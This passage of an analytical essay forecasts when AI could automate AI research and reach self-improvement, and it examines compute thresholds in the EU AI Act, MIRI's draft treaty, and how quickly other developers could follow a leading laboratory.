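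A tenfold rise in labour isn't enough to sustain the loop by the condition calculated earlier. If labour and compute are weighted equally, it raises research effort about threefold. Spread over the 29 index points that Anthropic gained in a year, that increase gives a product of about 0.26, but self-sustaining acceleration needs 1. Cotra's extrapolation therefore works only if the next points speed up research far more than the last ones did, or if research effort yields much more progress than the calibration assumes.

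Tadepalli objects to a different step. He accepts that METR's assessment is evidence about the automation of AI research, which is what METR studied. But people who expect superintelligence to take a long time usually think the obstacle comes afterwards, for example in collecting data from fields outside AI. The assessment doesn't cover that, so it gives them little reason to change their minds. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, takes a middle position. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, unless somebody deliberately slowed development.

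These revisions come mostly from a small group. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that even among people worried about AI takeover, most expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months. AI Futures starts from Anthropic's results, while Naam uses hardly any Anthropic data because the company hasn't released enough detail. A question about the length of real research tasks that Anthropic's models complete would directly test the disagreement between AI Futures and Naam.

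### Errors that shift the date

The most common error is treating automation as acceleration. Anyone who extrapolates the share of research that Claude leads, and then predicts superintelligence directly from the resulting date, is assuming that the feedback loop sustains itself.

Counting an efficiency gain twice makes the forecast date too early. If a forecaster multiplies Anthropic's 29 index points a year by 1.7 to account for AI assistance that the figure already includes, a 30-point gap seems to close in about seven months instead of a year. The tenfold gain in the worked forecast could also be counted twice, so it belongs there only if the discovery is larger than the ones that produced the historical trend.

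A forecast that ignores unreleased models will predict too late a date. Anthropic has not released the models behind its recent acceleration, according to The Indian Express. A question should therefore state whether it uses the date of the end of training, the first internal use or the public release. These dates can be months apart, which matters when the gap may close in less than two years.

Forecasters can also err by applying efficiency gains from frontier runs to small clusters. This has little effect on forecasts of when the first laboratory will reach recursive self-improvement, but a large effect on forecasts of who can follow.

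### Who could reach a falling bound

Suppose full automation needs 10²⁷ FLOP with today's algorithms. A laboratory with 100,000 chips, each performing 10¹⁵ operations a second, could do that training run in about 116 days. If the requirement falls threefold a year, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after 4.2 years, and a company with 1,000 such chips could then do the run, also in about 116 days. If it falls tenfold a year, it reaches 10²⁵ after two years. If the requirement starts at 10²⁹ instead, a threefold yearly fall takes 8.4 years to reach 10²⁵.

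The compute requirement will fall more slowly if new methods save less in smaller runs. Suppose the requirement is 10²⁷ FLOP, a new method saves a factor of 100 in a run of that size, and the saving grows with the cube root of compute. The new requirement is then about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, where the saving is only 32-fold, compared with 10²⁵ FLOP if the saving were 100-fold at every scale. At a threefold yearly rate, that difference delays smaller developers by about a year.

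The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer then has to evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents, but crossing the threshold isn't forbidden. In the example, the threshold would cover every developer capable of full automation for about four years, after which somebody could train an automated researcher with less compute. The European Commission could still cover such a model by changing the threshold or designating the model individually, if it noticed in time.

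DeepSeek-V3 shows how quickly a fixed compute threshold can become outdated. It matched Llama 3.1 405B five months after that model's release, but its final training run took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 4 × 10²⁵, if DeepSeek's figures are right. The EU's threshold lies between the two. DeepSeek was catching up to an existing model, though, so the compute needed for the first automated researcher is less likely to fall this fast.

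MIRI proposed stricter limits in a 2025 draft of an international agreement, which would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those above 10²². If the compute needed started at 10²⁷ FLOP and fell threefold a year, it would drop below the ban's threshold after 6.3 years. The draft therefore also restricts research that makes training more efficient. If these restrictions slowed the decline to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the threshold would take 17 years.

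Restrictions on research would be much harder to enforce than a cap on training runs. Barnett found that about half of the innovations in two leading models would have been possible with very little hardware, and a government can't easily detect eight chips or a theoretical insight. But if most large gains show up only in large runs, the cap alone would slow algorithmic progress. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP roughly equals Carlsmith's best guess for the computation in a human upbringing, so it would still permit a learning method as efficient as a person's, if someone found one.

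The lag of open models, whose weights anyone can download, behind closed ones gives some idea of how soon others could follow the first laboratory to build an automated researcher. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. This estimate covers only public models, so the lag behind laboratories' internal models is longer. Most leading open models also come from companies with large clusters of their own, and some may have learned from the outputs of closed models. The short lag is good evidence that a second well-funded company would soon match an automated researcher that the first laboratory had released. If the first laboratory kept its system private, competitors could not learn from its outputs, and the lag for released models would be a poor guide to how long they would need to match it.
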